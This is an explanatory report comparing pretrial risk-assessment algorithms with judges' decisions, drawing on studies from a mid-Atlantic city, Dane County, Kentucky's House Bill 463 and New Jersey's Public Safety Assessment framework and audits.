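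Low-skill judges were much less likely than high-skill ones to release people who had no telephone number or who lived outside the state, though neither is a good indicator of risk. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people about whom a pretrial officer had raised a warning, though both the charge and the warning predict misconduct. They also overreacted after hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime. Someone else had usually released that person, so the case provided almost no information about the next defendant. Over the following four shifts, low-skill judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rates hardly changed.

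High-skill judges set money bail less often and relied more on other conditions, such as drug treatment, supervision or an order to stay away from a victim. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the high-skill judges said they put less weight on race and more on mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford.

That last difference raises a question about what the study measures. Effective drug treatment, like probation officers' extra supervision, would improve a judge's record even if she predicted misconduct no better than the algorithm. Some of the high-skill judges' advantage may come from choosing better conditions. A score that only ranks people by risk cannot choose conditions, so the result supports keeping a person in the decision for a reason other than prediction.

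Angelova and colleagues caution that their estimates for single judges are too noisy to identify good and bad ones reliably. The estimates would therefore be a shaky basis for letting only the best judges override the algorithm. Judges do differ in skill, since a judge who was one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of her cases was on average about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

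### One judge in Dane County

In the Dane County trial, a judge at a first hearing chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is release on a written promise without a deposit. A local decision framework turned scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool New Jersey uses statewide, into a recommendation for one or the other. The judge received the recommendation in a random half of cases and decided without it in the rest. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases, all first arrests.

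Bail judges can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have committed no new crime on a signature bond, and a false negative is a signature bond for someone who then commits one. Selective labels hide the false positives, because researchers can't see what someone given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. But chance determined whether the judge saw the score in each case, so both halves should contain the same share of defendants who would have committed no new crime on a signature bond. Each of these defendants gets either a signature bond, which researchers can see, or cash bail, which is the hidden mistake. If the judge correctly gives signature bonds to 3 more people in every 100 when the score is available, there must be 3 fewer needless cash bails in every 100. Researchers can therefore learn how much showing the score changes the number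 of false positives, but not the total.

Showing the judge the score changed accuracy very little. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in just over 30 per cent of cases. Seeing the recommendation increased the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, but neither kind of mistake changed by a statistically significant amount. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) argues more generally that tests of a model's accuracy give little assurance that its predictions will improve outcomes when people use them.

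Judges made every decision in the trial, so the researchers had to estimate how the algorithm would have performed alone. They worked out its recommendation for every defendant and used the outcomes they could observe, which gave a range of possible error rates rather than a single figure. They could still establish that following the recommendation every time would have produced substantially more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did. They found no clear difference in false negatives. They also asked Llama3, a general-purpose language model, to make the decisions from the same facts, and it too was harsher than the judge.

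According to the abstract, algorithms alone classified defendants worse than the judge did, but some of the detailed results are weaker than that. When both kinds of mistake are counted together, the algorithm was clearly worse for non-white arrestees. For defendants as a whole, the evidence clearly favours the judge only if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond that ends in a new crime. Below that ratio, the evidence is inconclusive. The evidence did not favour the algorithm at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

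These interim results cover about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. A judge who keeps seeing scores may also start to apply their logic in cases without one, which would make the score look less useful than it is. The researchers used only first arrests partly to limit this risk.

### Why the two results differ

Strictness probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. When the Dane County judge and the PSA recommendation differed, the recommendation was usually stricter, and a stricter rule tends to impose more needless bail even if it ranks people well. Angelova and colleagues controlled for strictness by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation as the judge would receive it, cutoffs included.

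In an invented example, 25 of 100 defendants would commit a new crime if they got a signature bond. The judge imposes cash bail on 20 of the 100, and the tool recommends it for 40.

| Who gets cash bail | Would have offended | Needless cash bail | Offended on a signature bond | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's 20 | 8 | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| The tool's 40 | 16 | 24 | 9 | 33 |
| The 20 with the highest scores | 10 | 10 | 15 | 25 |

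The tool does worse than the judge if it flags 40 people and better if it flags 20, although the scores are the same in both rows. A study like the one in Dane County compares the judge with the middle row, and one like Angelova and colleagues' compares the judge with the bottom row. If Dane County resembled this example, the right response would be to move the cutoff.

As in the probation example, the comparison is simpler when both lists are the same length. When the judge and the score each flag 20 people, the score makes fewer mistakes of both kinds (15 and 10, against the judge's 17 and 12), so it does better whichever kind is considered worse. When the score flags 40, the result depends on which kind is considered worse.

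The tools differ too. The mid-Atlantic city built its score from data on its own defendants and kept updating it, whereas the PSA is a ready-made formula that courts in many places apply to their own populations. Neither study can show how much this matters, because no court used both tools. Pretrial tools generally predict only moderately well, which leaves room for a good judge to do better. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research on AI in judicial decisions, cites a 2021 review of six such tools, including the PSA, in which the AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73.

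The Dane County trial involved a single judge, who may have been a good one, since even in the other city about one judge in ten beat the algorithm. A trial with one judge cannot separate the effect of the algorithm from the judge's skill. A larger trial with many judges could show whether the score helps some of them and distracts others.

The studies also measured different things. Angelova and colleagues counted missed court dates and new arrests together, and treated defendants who could not pay money bail as detained. The Dane County results concern new criminal activity. Judges there chose between cash bail and a signature bond, and some people given cash bail pay it and go home. Only the Dane County trial tested whether giving judges the score helps, by comparing decisions with and without it. Angelova and colleagues show that judges who had the score would have done better, on average,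 to release defendants in the order it ranked them.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that comparisons of human and algorithmic predictions in the wider literature also give mixed results. They find that risk scores have so far changed pretrial and sentencing decisions only modestly, and that there is little evidence on when overrides help or hurt.

### Judges who follow the recommendation often

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study from the US research organisation RAND, examines cases where a tool recommended release. Judges varied widely, with 15 per cent following the recommendation less than 40 per cent of the time and 22 per cent following it more than 70 per cent of the time. Judges who departed from it often gave more weight to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge than the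 tool does.

Judges who often followed the advice released more than three times as many defendants as those who seldom did. Yet the recidivism rate among all the defendants assigned to them was not measurably different, and racial disparities in detention were smaller. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the judges who seldom followed the recommendations did so more often, they could release more defendants without reducing public safety.

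That conclusion assumes that the reluctant judges would get the same results as the willing ones if they changed their habits. The two groups also differed in the areas they represented, their ages and their earlier careers, and nothing the researchers observed explained half of the variation in how often judges followed the tool. Still, the finding is consistent with the one from the mid-Atlantic city, where judges who released more defendants did not see higher rates of misconduct, and in both places leniency led to less misconduct than the stricter judges presumably feared.

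Angelova and colleagues asked whether judges chose the right people for a given number of releases. The RAND researchers instead compared judges who released very different numbers of people, and their findings bear on how many people a court should release.

### Which release rate is right

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) estimated in a simulation that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.8 per cent with no change in the jailing rate, or cut the jail population by up to 42 per cent with no increase in crime. People still have to choose which of these goals to pursue, or how to combine them.

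The mid-Atlantic data show how much depends on this choice. The working paper's figures allow a rough calculation for every 1,000 defendants.

| Policy | Released | Commit misconduct | Detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges as they were | 830 | 132 | 170 |
| Score, at the judges' release rate | 830 | 112 | 170 |
| Release everyone | 1,000 | 147 | 0 |

Replacing the judges' decisions with the score's would release the same number of people and prevent about 20 cases of misconduct, so the score does better than the judges however bad misconduct is relative to needless detention. Releasing everyone would free 170 more people than the score does, of whom about 35 would commit misconduct and about 135 would not. Releasing everyone is therefore better than using the score at the judges' release rate only if a case of misconduct is less than about four times as bad as detaining someone needlessly.

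Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the score at the judges' release rate would save society about $2.8 million a year, and that releasing everyone would bring about $58 million a year in earnings and government benefits. The second figure is less certain because it relies on extrapolation and on estimates from earlier research. It also leaves out the extra misconduct, because the researchers measured misconduct as a rate among released people, and that rate would fall slightly even as the number of cases rose. But if the figures are anywhere near right, the choice of release rate matters far more than whether judges or the algorithm rank the defendants.

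Accuracy at a fixed release rate does not show whether a court detains too many people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold a normative question rather than an empirical one. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist interviewed for Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, likewise calls the question of when to jail people before trial philosophical and political.

Politics already affects how often judges override the algorithm in individual cases. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive partisan election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. They soon returned to their usual habits, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. An administrator who saw only the lower override rate might have thought that oversight was improving, when judges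 were temporarily detaining more people.

### An audit needs disagreement

Angelova and colleagues could estimate what the algorithm would have done only because the judges disagreed with it and with one another. Judges' release rates ranged from just above 70 per cent to over 95 per cent, and the researchers used the lenient judges' decisions to learn about people whom the strict ones detained. If every judge had released the same kinds of defendants, the researchers would have had no variation from which to extrapolate.

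Judges released 54 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, and the misconduct rate among them was 14.8 percentage points higher than among low-risk defendants released as recommended. This shows that the score identifies riskier people, and anyone arguing for a different cutoff could start from the same records. If judges had always followed the recommendation, nobody in the high-risk group would have gone free, and the court could not have found out whether it was detaining harmless people.

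Even a randomised trial depends on overrides to show when an algorithm has recommended cash bail needlessly. In Dane County, the researchers could see that the PSA had done this because the judge gave some people signature bonds against its recommendation, and many of them then committed no crime. If the judge had followed every recommendation, the trial would have contained no evidence of those mistakes.

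Letting judges override the score therefore provides some of the evidence for auditing the whole system, even when most of the individual overrides are poor. A court that responded to the 90 per cent figure by making the score binding might have less misconduct for a while, but it would lose much of its ability to detect when the score had gone wrong. A default that judges may depart from, like the one Kentucky's legislature sets, weakens the evidence less, as long as some judges do depart from it.

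How a court assigns its cases matters for the same reason. The audit in this city depended on a shift rota that matched defendants with judges more or less by chance. If the chief judge had sent the hardest cases to the most experienced judges, differences between judges would have reflected differences between their defendants, and the comparison would have failed.

Disagreement between judges is also unfair to defendants. Two people with the same record could have very different chances of going home depending on which judge was on duty. That inconsistency is one reason courts adopted risk scores. A court could keep the evidence and reduce the unfairness by having its judges follow the score more closely while releasing a small, randomly chosen share of defendants just above the cutoff. It would then have to justify the random releases to the public and to the defendants who were not chosen.

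## Kentucky: the legislature sets the default and judges may depart from it

A legislature can change how courts treat defendants without altering the risk score or removing judges' power to depart from it. Kentucky did this in June 2011, when House Bill 463 made release without money bail the default for most people under arrest. Judges could still set money bail if they gave a reason, and they continued to do so in about half of the cases the default covered.

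### Twelve questions and a phone call

Kentucky's pretrial officers, who work for the courts, have scored defendants since 1976. In March 2011 they began using a new version with twelve yes-or-no questions. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points. An earlier missed court date and the lack of a verified local address each added 2 points.

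A hypothetical defendant with a pending case (7 points), a misdemeanour conviction (2), no verified address (2), no steady means of support (1) and a missed court date (2) would score 14 points, which is high-risk. Under the version that officers used until March 2011, she would have scored 12, which was moderate. The state had changed seven of the weights, dropped a question and raised the line between moderate and high by one point. This changed the label of everyone in her position, although no judge had made a different decision about any of them.

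*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how judges set bail by telephone. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, also listened to eight sample calls. Within 24 hours of booking, a pretrial officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge decided within minutes. The defendant was not on the line, and no prosecutor had reviewed the charge. The officer gave the judge the risk level but not the points, so the judge could not tell a score of 6 from a score of 13.

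### The new default

House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011, after a decade of sharp growth in the number of people incarcerated. Until then, the officer and the judge could leave the risk level out of their call. The law required judges to consider it and recommended release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge who wanted money bail for a low- or moderate-risk defendant had to give a reason, but a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

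Those words can be applied broadly. The Intercept (2020) interviewed Demontez Campbell, whom police arrested for burglary in 2018 at his home in Hardin County. The authorities treated him as a flight risk because he came from Louisville, about an hour's drive away.

About 90 per cent of cases in Albright's data were low or moderate risk, but before the law judges had released only 32 per cent of defendants without money bail. With the same predictions, the state could have kept release at that level by recommending it only for scores below 4. Instead, it made the system-level choice to recommend release for scores below 14, and so told judges to be far more lenient than they had been.

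### How many more people went home

Law professor Megan Stevenson examined the results in "Assessing Risk Assessment in Action" (*Minnesota Law Review*, 2018), using data on more than a million criminal cases. She used an interrupted time series, which compares the level and trend of an outcome before and after a known date. With this design, anything else that changed on the same date looks like an effect of the risk score. House Bill 463 was about 150 pages long, and it also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, which changed who came before a judge.

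Stevenson found a marked change in the bail that judges set, but only a small increase in release. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the release rate would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed the recommendations, but it rose by only 4. Bail changed more than release partly because some defendants can pay money bail and would go home even if the judge kept the money condition.

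Missed court dates and new crimes before trial also increased, as one would expect from a law that mainly raised the number of releases. The simulations in which an algorithm frees more people with no extra crime assume that the court also gets better at choosing whom to release. Kentucky's judges already used the score in most cases, so the law gave them little new information.

Stevenson found that judges returned to their earlier habits over the following years. According to Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*, by 2016 more than half of the gain had disappeared and changes in the law had given judges more leeway to ignore recommendations. Kentucky also replaced its score with the Public Safety Assessment in July 2013, so the later years do not show how the original arrangement would have fared.

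Virginia had a similar experience with sentencing. Judges there receive a risk score for people convicted of certain felonies and are free to disregard it. *Judging Risk*, by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, found that judges' use of the score varied widely, although reformers had praised the state as a national model. Their survey also found judges divided over whether risk assessment belonged in sentencing. A later article by Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but it found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Judges were also lenient towards young defendants, whose age raises their scores. Many judges think young people deserve less blame, so these departures reflect an aim other than predicting risk.

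### The same predictions, with a recommendation added

Stevenson measured the effect of the whole law, while Albright wanted to know how much of it came from the recommendation. Courts usually introduce a score and a recommendation together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Kentucky kept the same scoring method from March 2011 to June 2013 and introduced the recommendation during that period. The recommendation applied only to scores below 14, so high-risk cases could serve as a comparison group.

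She analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions, excluding offences for which the law told police to stop making arrests. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent, for low and moderate scorers, with no similar rise for high scorers. Judges still set money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it. Despite these frequent overrides, the recommendation had a large effect because the legislature had set the default so far from what judges were used to doing.

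Albright then compared defendants close to the cutoff. Someone with 13 points and someone with 14 pose nearly the same risk, but after June 2011 the recommendation covered only the person with 13. Judges were then 12.7 percentage points more likely to release people just below the cutoff without money bail than people just above it. The difference had been 6.5 percentage points before June 2011, because people just above the cutoff were labelled "high" rather than "moderate" risk and were more likely to have a felony conviction. The remaining 6.2 percentage points are the effect of the recommendation. Judges released only 16 per cent of people with 14 points without money bail, so this is an increase of about 40 per cent for marginal cases.

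The law also made it compulsory to consider the risk level, so some judges may have been reacting to a level they had not asked about before. To estimate how often this happened, Albright used the threshold between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The difference in leniency across that threshold was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges respond to the label in the same way whenever they hear it, the ratio of these figures implies that they were already using risk levels in about 80 per cent of cases before the law.

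At the line between moderate and high, the label itself could have accounted for at most 8.1 points (6.5 ÷ 0.8), a fifth of which is 1.6. The effect of the recommendation alone is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which Albright reports as an increase of 30 to 40 per cent. The range is less certain than it looks, because she had less than three months of data from before the law.

Another check supports the same conclusion. Albright looked at people charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk points. Any judge would know they were low-risk, so the label could add almost no information. Yet their rate of release without money bail also rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

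### Cover for a mistake

If the recommendation told judges nothing new, it must have changed something other than their predictions. Albright suggests that it changed what a mistake would cost them. Kentucky's judges are elected. Everyone can see the mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, while a needless detention stays hidden. In her model, a judge sets money bail when

(chance that money bail keeps the person in jail) × (cost to the judge of jailing someone) < (chance of misconduct after release) × (cost to the judge of being blamed for it)

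Suppose a defendant has a 20 per cent chance of misconduct if released and a 50 per cent chance of being jailed if the judge sets money bail. The judge counts being blamed for a release as a loss of 4 units and jailing someone as a loss of 1. Her expected loss is 0.5 from money bail and 0.8 from release, so she sets money bail. If the legislature recommends release, she can tell angry voters that she followed the law. If that halves her loss from blame, her expected loss from release falls to 0.4 and she chooses release, although her estimate of the risk has not changed.

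Albright gives some anecdotal support for this. In New York, judges have said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail went on to kill, and a prosecutor faced calls for his removal partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. The Kentucky data fit her explanation, but they also fit others. Judges may have felt a duty to follow the legislature, or found it easier to accept the default than to give even a short reason for departing from it. Her results are strong evidence against the idea that a recommendation only conveys information, but they do not show which of the remaining explanations is right.

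The difference matters when designing such a rule. If judges were seeking cover, lawmakers who recommend release take on part of the blame for what released people do. If judges were avoiding effort, a longer form would do more than a clearer recommendation. In either case, both overrides and the gradual return to old habits depend partly on incentives that the people in charge of the system have created.

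### The same score in different counties

Albright's 2019 working paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that judges departed from the recommended default more often for Black defendants at the moderate risk level than for similar white defendants. Criminal Legal News quotes Stevenson as saying that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and a sign of higher risk for Black defendants.

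Albright (2024), in an earlier draft of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that the recommendation raised release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law, the two groups were treated almost the same at the low and moderate risk levels. Afterwards, white defendants at those levels were about 10 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to avoid money bail.

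Black defendants also had higher scores on average, but that explains only part of the racial gap in release without money bail. If judges had followed every recommendation, Black defendants across all risk levels would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get such a release. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

Most of the racial difference in the law's effect arose because judges with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race. When Albright allowed each judge to respond to the law differently, the difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. The following example shows the arithmetic for an invented state with two judges.

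| Judge | White defendants | Black defendants | Released without money bail before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 100 | 30% | 50% |
| B | 600 | 400 | 30% | 30% |

Each judge treats Black and white defendants alike, both before and after the legislature sets the default. But statewide, release without money bail rises from 30 to 42 per cent for white defendants and to only 34 per cent for Black defendants. This gap comes from where police arrested each defendant, so reviewing decisions one at a time would not reveal it.

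Stevenson's article had similarly found that the law had no remaining effect on racial disparities once she allowed for different trends in different court circuits. The 2019 finding may still be right, since some judges may well have read the same label differently for Black and white defendants. But differences within a judge's caseload seem to account for less of the statewide gap than differences between courts.

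It is unclear why judges with more Black defendants responded less. Albright suspects that they expected less political cover in racially mixed places. The relationship stayed about the same size when she tested other explanations, including experience, contested elections and local crime. However, it lost statistical significance once she controlled for whether a county was rural. The April 2025 version of her paper omits the analysis of race.

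*Are Algorithms Increasing Bias*, a commentary in the *Kentucky Law Journal*, attributes the disparities to the tools and proposes more research, training for judges and perhaps a completely new algorithm. A new algorithm might reduce the part of the gap that comes from different scores, but it would do little about the larger part, which arose among people with the same scores.

### Release without a phone call

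Kentucky's courts later removed the judge from some decisions. Under the administrative release programme, which became statewide in 2017, pretrial officers release people charged with certain non-violent misdemeanours without phoning a judge if their risk scores are low enough. The state Supreme Court authorised the programme, so the court's rule replaces both the recommendation and the judge's decision in these cases. In a separate working paper, *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, Albright found that more people were released under automatic release, but more court dates were missed.

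Within the eligible group, judges can no longer return to old habits, and a defendant's chance of release no longer depends on which judge answers the phone. The programme also makes the rule easier to check, because the officers release everyone who qualifies and so selective labels are not a problem within the group. The courts still cannot see how the people just outside the rule whom judges detain would have behaved if released.

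Some discretion moves to an earlier stage, when the police choose the charge. Eligibility for the programme depends on that charge, and in Kentucky no prosecutor reviews it before the bail decision. An officer who picks a more serious charge can make someone ineligible, and a count of judges' overrides would not include that decision.

### Who was counting the departures

From the start, Kentucky could have counted how often judges departed from the default, because a single pretrial agency serves all 120 counties and the courts hold data on every criminal case. A monthly table of releases without money bail, broken down by judge, risk level and race, would have shown the gap opening in the summer of 2011.

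Criminal Legal News reports that nobody oversaw how judges used or rejected the scores. One sentence in a magazine is thin evidence for such a broad claim, but the best-known findings about the departures came from academics, who used data that court staff had shared and published seven years or more after the law. The state paid more attention to the score. A validation study appeared in 2010, officers got new weights in 2011, and the state replaced the tool in 2013, but none of this addressed the departures.

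Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for departing from the default, but they gave it by phone, and the court data that Albright used do not show what the judge and the officer discussed. Federal probation officers put their reasons in writing, so researchers could analyse them later. Having to give a reason might make a judge pause, but if nobody collects the reasons, the legislature cannot learn from them whether "flight risk" meant a missed court date or a home address in another county.

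Garrett and Monahan point out that criminal justice, unlike other areas of law, has no detailed regulations on the use of risk assessment. Stevenson, in an opinion piece for *The Hill*, argued that judges should be accountable for how they use the scores, especially where voters elect them, and that the public needs to see both that use and its results. But a Kentucky judge whose release figures appeared in the local paper might become more cautious, as the mid-Atlantic bail judges did before an election, rather than more faithful to the law. A confidential report comparing each judge's departures with those of colleagues who have similar defendants would carry less of that risk, but voters could not assess the results.

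## New Jersey: judges decide each case and the courts audit the results

New Jersey's courts do much of the counting that Kentucky's did not do. Since the state's reform law took effect in January 2017, one institution, the judiciary, has scored defendants, written the rule that turns scores into recommendations, decided the cases and reported on the results. It has also revised the rule several times, sometimes after complaints about particular cases and sometimes because the legislature required it.

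### From arrest to detention hearing

The police first decide whether to seek a complaint-summons, which lets the person go home with a court date, or a complaint-warrant, which keeps them in jail until a first hearing. Under a directive from the New Jersey Attorney General's Office, police and prosecutors see a preliminary risk score before they choose, and a judge or other judicial officer must approve a warrant. In the first half of 2025, 54 per cent of the state's 42,120 defendants received a summons, according to New Jersey Courts' *Initial Release Decisions for Criminal Justice Reform Eligible Defendants*.

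Defendants with a warrant get a full Public Safety Assessment (PSA). New Jersey Courts list nine inputs:

- age at arrest
- whether the current charge is violent
- whether another charge was pending at the time of the offence
- any earlier conviction for a disorderly persons offence (roughly, a misdemeanour)
- any earlier conviction for an indictable offence
- any earlier violent conviction
- missed court dates in the past two years
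- older missed court dates
- any earlier sentence to incarceration

Unlike Kentucky's older score, the PSA does not count a person's address or means of support, and staff can calculate it without an interview. It produces the two six-point scales and the violence flag.

Even these inputs have to be defined. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in US pretrial systems. One manager said counties in her state calculated PSA scores differently because each had to interpret the risk factors itself, and a category such as "violent" does not match local criminal codes neatly. New Jersey uses one statewide list of violent offences, so whoever edits it changes the scores of everyone with the affected offences.

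Pretrial staff then apply the decision framework and send the judge a recommendation, which ranges from release without monitoring to no release. The judge must normally decide on release within 48 hours of the defendant's arrival in jail. If the prosecutor asks for detention, the court holds a separate hearing, where the state must prove by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would be enough. The law presumes release unless the charge is murder or carries a possible life sentence. Appeals courts can reverse a judge who abuses this discretion.

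| Stage | Power over the single case | Power over the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Summons or warrant | Police officer, and the judicial officer who approves a warrant | Attorney General's directives and court rules |
| Risk scores | Pretrial staff | Court administrators, with the foundation that developed the PSA |
| Recommendation | Pretrial staff | Supreme Court, and the legislature for some charges |
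| Request for detention | Prosecutor | Legislature and Attorney General |
| Release or detention | Judge, subject to appeal | Legislature and Supreme Court |

Prosecutors have a large effect on who stays in jail, because a judge can detain a defendant only if a prosecutor requests it. In the first half of 2025, prosecutors requested detention in 41 per cent of warrant cases and later withdrew about a fifth of those requests. Judges granted 62 per cent of the rest, and so detained 20 per cent of defendants with warrants, or 9 per cent of all defendants.

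County figures from New Jersey Courts show how much detention depends on the prosecutor. In Atlantic County, prosecutors sought detention for 80 per cent of defendants with warrants, compared with 22 per cent in Passaic. Judges in Atlantic granted a smaller share of the requests they decided (58 per cent, compared with 71 in Passaic), but the county still detained 45 per cent of defendants with warrants and Passaic only 15 per cent. Part of this gap arises before the prosecutor's decision, because police in Passaic use warrants more freely. As a share of all defendants, including those with a summons, Atlantic detained about 16 per cent and Passaic about 8, and a review of judges' decisions alone would miss most of this difference.

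Some legislators want judges to have more power. In the New Jersey Senate Judiciary Committee's *Committee Meeting of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2024), Senator Jon Bramnick pointed out that a federal judge can detain someone without a prosecutor's request. The committee's chair, Brian Stack, suggested that state judges should have the same discretion.

### How prosecutors got the rule changed

The New Jersey Supreme Court approved the first framework after consulting its administrators and Marie VanNostrand, an expert on pretrial release. The court's *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018) quotes the judiciary's explanation that the framework depends mainly on the charges and on "the risk that the criminal justice system is willing to tolerate".

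Prosecutors soon objected to the level of risk the courts had chosen. In April 2017, the New Jersey Attorney General's Office (2017) wrote to Glenn Grant, the judiciary's administrative director, about eight cases it thought the PSA and the framework had handled badly. In one, police stopped a car in Paterson and found the driver carrying a handgun loaded with hollow-point bullets. He scored 1 on both scales, and the judge followed the recommendation to release him without monitoring. In another, a man allegedly pointed a handgun at his stepdaughter's boyfriend. He scored 2 for missed court dates and 3 for new criminal activity, and was released and ordered to report by phone once a month.

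The prosecutors had not asked for detention in either case. Their office explained that low scores and recommendations for release were practical obstacles to detention. The prosecutors could still have asked, since the recommendation is not binding, but they instead sought a rule change that would make a recommendation against release automatic for a range of gun charges, dangerous flight from the police by car, and anyone arrested while on pretrial release, probation or parole.

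They got part of it the following month. According to New Jersey Courts' *Supreme Court Approves Changes to Pretrial Release Recommendations for Gun Crimes*, 13 weapons offences would now lead to a recommendation of no release, and eight others to stricter monitoring. Defendants arrested again would get a no-release recommendation only if they had charges pending from two earlier releases. The announcement does not mention flight by car. The changes followed talks with prosecutors and the Public Defender's office, and an analysis by the Arnold Foundation, which created the PSA. The announcement gives no figures from that analysis, and the eight cases that prosecutors picked cannot show how often defendants with gun charges reoffend.

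### *Mercedes* and the weight of a charge

The framework's automatic recommendations led to a legal problem in the case of Hassan Travis, who had a job and no criminal record and scored 1 on both scales. Prosecutors had charged him with first-degree robbery, for which the framework recommends no release regardless of score. A court rule at the time allowed judges to treat that recommendation as sufficient evidence for detention. The legislature had given people accused of robbery a presumption of release, but the framework and the court rule together could cancel it based on the charge alone.

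The Supreme Court closed this route in May 2018, when it decided Travis's appeal together with Jonathan Mercedes's. It held that a recommendation based only on the type of charge cannot by itself justify detention, unless the statute presumes detention for that charge. It removed the disputed wording from the rule and allowed some people already in jail to ask for a new hearing. A directive from New Jersey Courts (2018) set out the procedure, which was open only to people detained solely because of such a recommendation.

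Judges could still rely heavily on the recommendation and still had to explain any departure from it. Justice Barry Albin agreed with the ruling but noted that a judge who released someone like Travis would have to justify following the presumption the legislature had created. He hoped the courts would reconsider the framework.

Mercedes's own case shows what a judge can catch in a single decision. Prosecutors had charged him over a shooting and later over 349 bags of heroin. His scores rose from 4 and 4 in the first case to 5 and 6 in the second, partly because staff had counted the shooting as a pending charge. The trial judge questioned that count, since police had arrested Mercedes on both sets of charges at the same time and he had never been on release for the shooting. The Supreme Court agreed that it was an error and suggested a wrong arrest date on a form might have caused it. The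 court also noted that the judge and the lawyers might not have had the definition of "pending charge" in front of them. Court administrators then put the definition on the judiciary's website, where it could help in later cases.

The Supreme Court was less persuaded by the judge's other reasons for releasing Mercedes. It found that he had treated two drug convictions as one and apparently given little weight to nine missed court dates, and it sent the case back for a new decision. An audit probably would not have found the error in the score, because one wrong entry hardly affects a statewide average. The judge found it, but his own errors were discovered only because the prosecutors appealed.

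### Gun charges return to the rule

In 2022, the legislature did the opposite of what Albin had hoped. Under a new law, pretrial staff must recommend no release for a list of gun crimes, and a judge who finds probable cause may treat that recommendation as enough to overcome the presumption of release. In his directive to the courts, Grant stressed that the law did not presume detention and that the state still had to meet the same standard of proof. No other recommendation could be enough to overcome the presumption. The legislature changed the statute because *Mercedes* had rejected a similar rule, partly for conflicting with the earlier version.

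The two gun cases from 2017 would now lead to different recommendations. The November 2024 version of the New Jersey Courts framework recommends no release for aggravated assault combined with a firearm charge, which would cover the man who pointed the handgun. The driver in Paterson had only weapons charges, and the law exempts simple unlawful possession of a handgun. The framework would raise his recommendation by one level, to a monthly phone call. The same version added two burglary offences that the legislature had created a month earlier.

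Some lawmakers also want to change the score. According to BillTrack50, a bill would make firearm charges a risk factor in the PSA, after a state commission found in September 2024 that the tool failed to reflect how dangerous firearms are. The change makes sense if past cases show that people with gun charges reoffend more often than their scores suggest. If legislators simply think gun crime deserves more caution, the framework is the better place for that judgement. Putting it in the score could make the predictions less accurate, and judges could not tell how much of the score was prediction and how much was policy.

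### The audit for 2022 to 2024

The judiciary's report for 2022 to 2024 examines defendants arrested from 2021 to 2023. Staff calculated a "research" PSA score for every defendant in the court's records, including people who got a summons and so never had a full assessment. They followed released defendants until the case ended or 31 October of the year after arrest, whichever came first. Defendants with higher scores were more likely to face new charges, and those with the violence flag were more likely to face a new violent charge.

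| Defendants on pretrial release | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 1 for new criminal activity: any new charge | 11.6% | 13.0% | 10.9% |
| Score of 6 for new criminal activity: any new charge | 58.2% | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| No violence flag: new violent charge | 8.5% | 8.5% | 7.7% |
| Violence flag: new violent charge | 17.1% | 15.8% | 20.3% |

These results are good evidence that the PSA distinguishes lower-risk from higher-risk defendants, and New Jersey Courts conclude that it works as intended. Summons cases strengthen the evidence, because those defendants went home without a judge deciding whom to release.

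There is much less evidence about the cutoffs. The framework recommends no release at a score of 6 but not at 5, and the report does not give the new-charge rates for scores 2 to 5. If 60 per cent of people with a 5 had faced new charges in 2023, they would be almost as risky as those with a 6, and such different recommendations would be hard to justify. The score would also rank people correctly if the rate were 35 per cent, but the cutoff would then look more reasonable.

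Even among released defendants with a score of 6, about a third faced no new charge in 2023, and some of the others' charges were minor. About four in five people with the violence flag faced no new violent charge. The flag is enough for a recommendation against release if the current charge is also violent.

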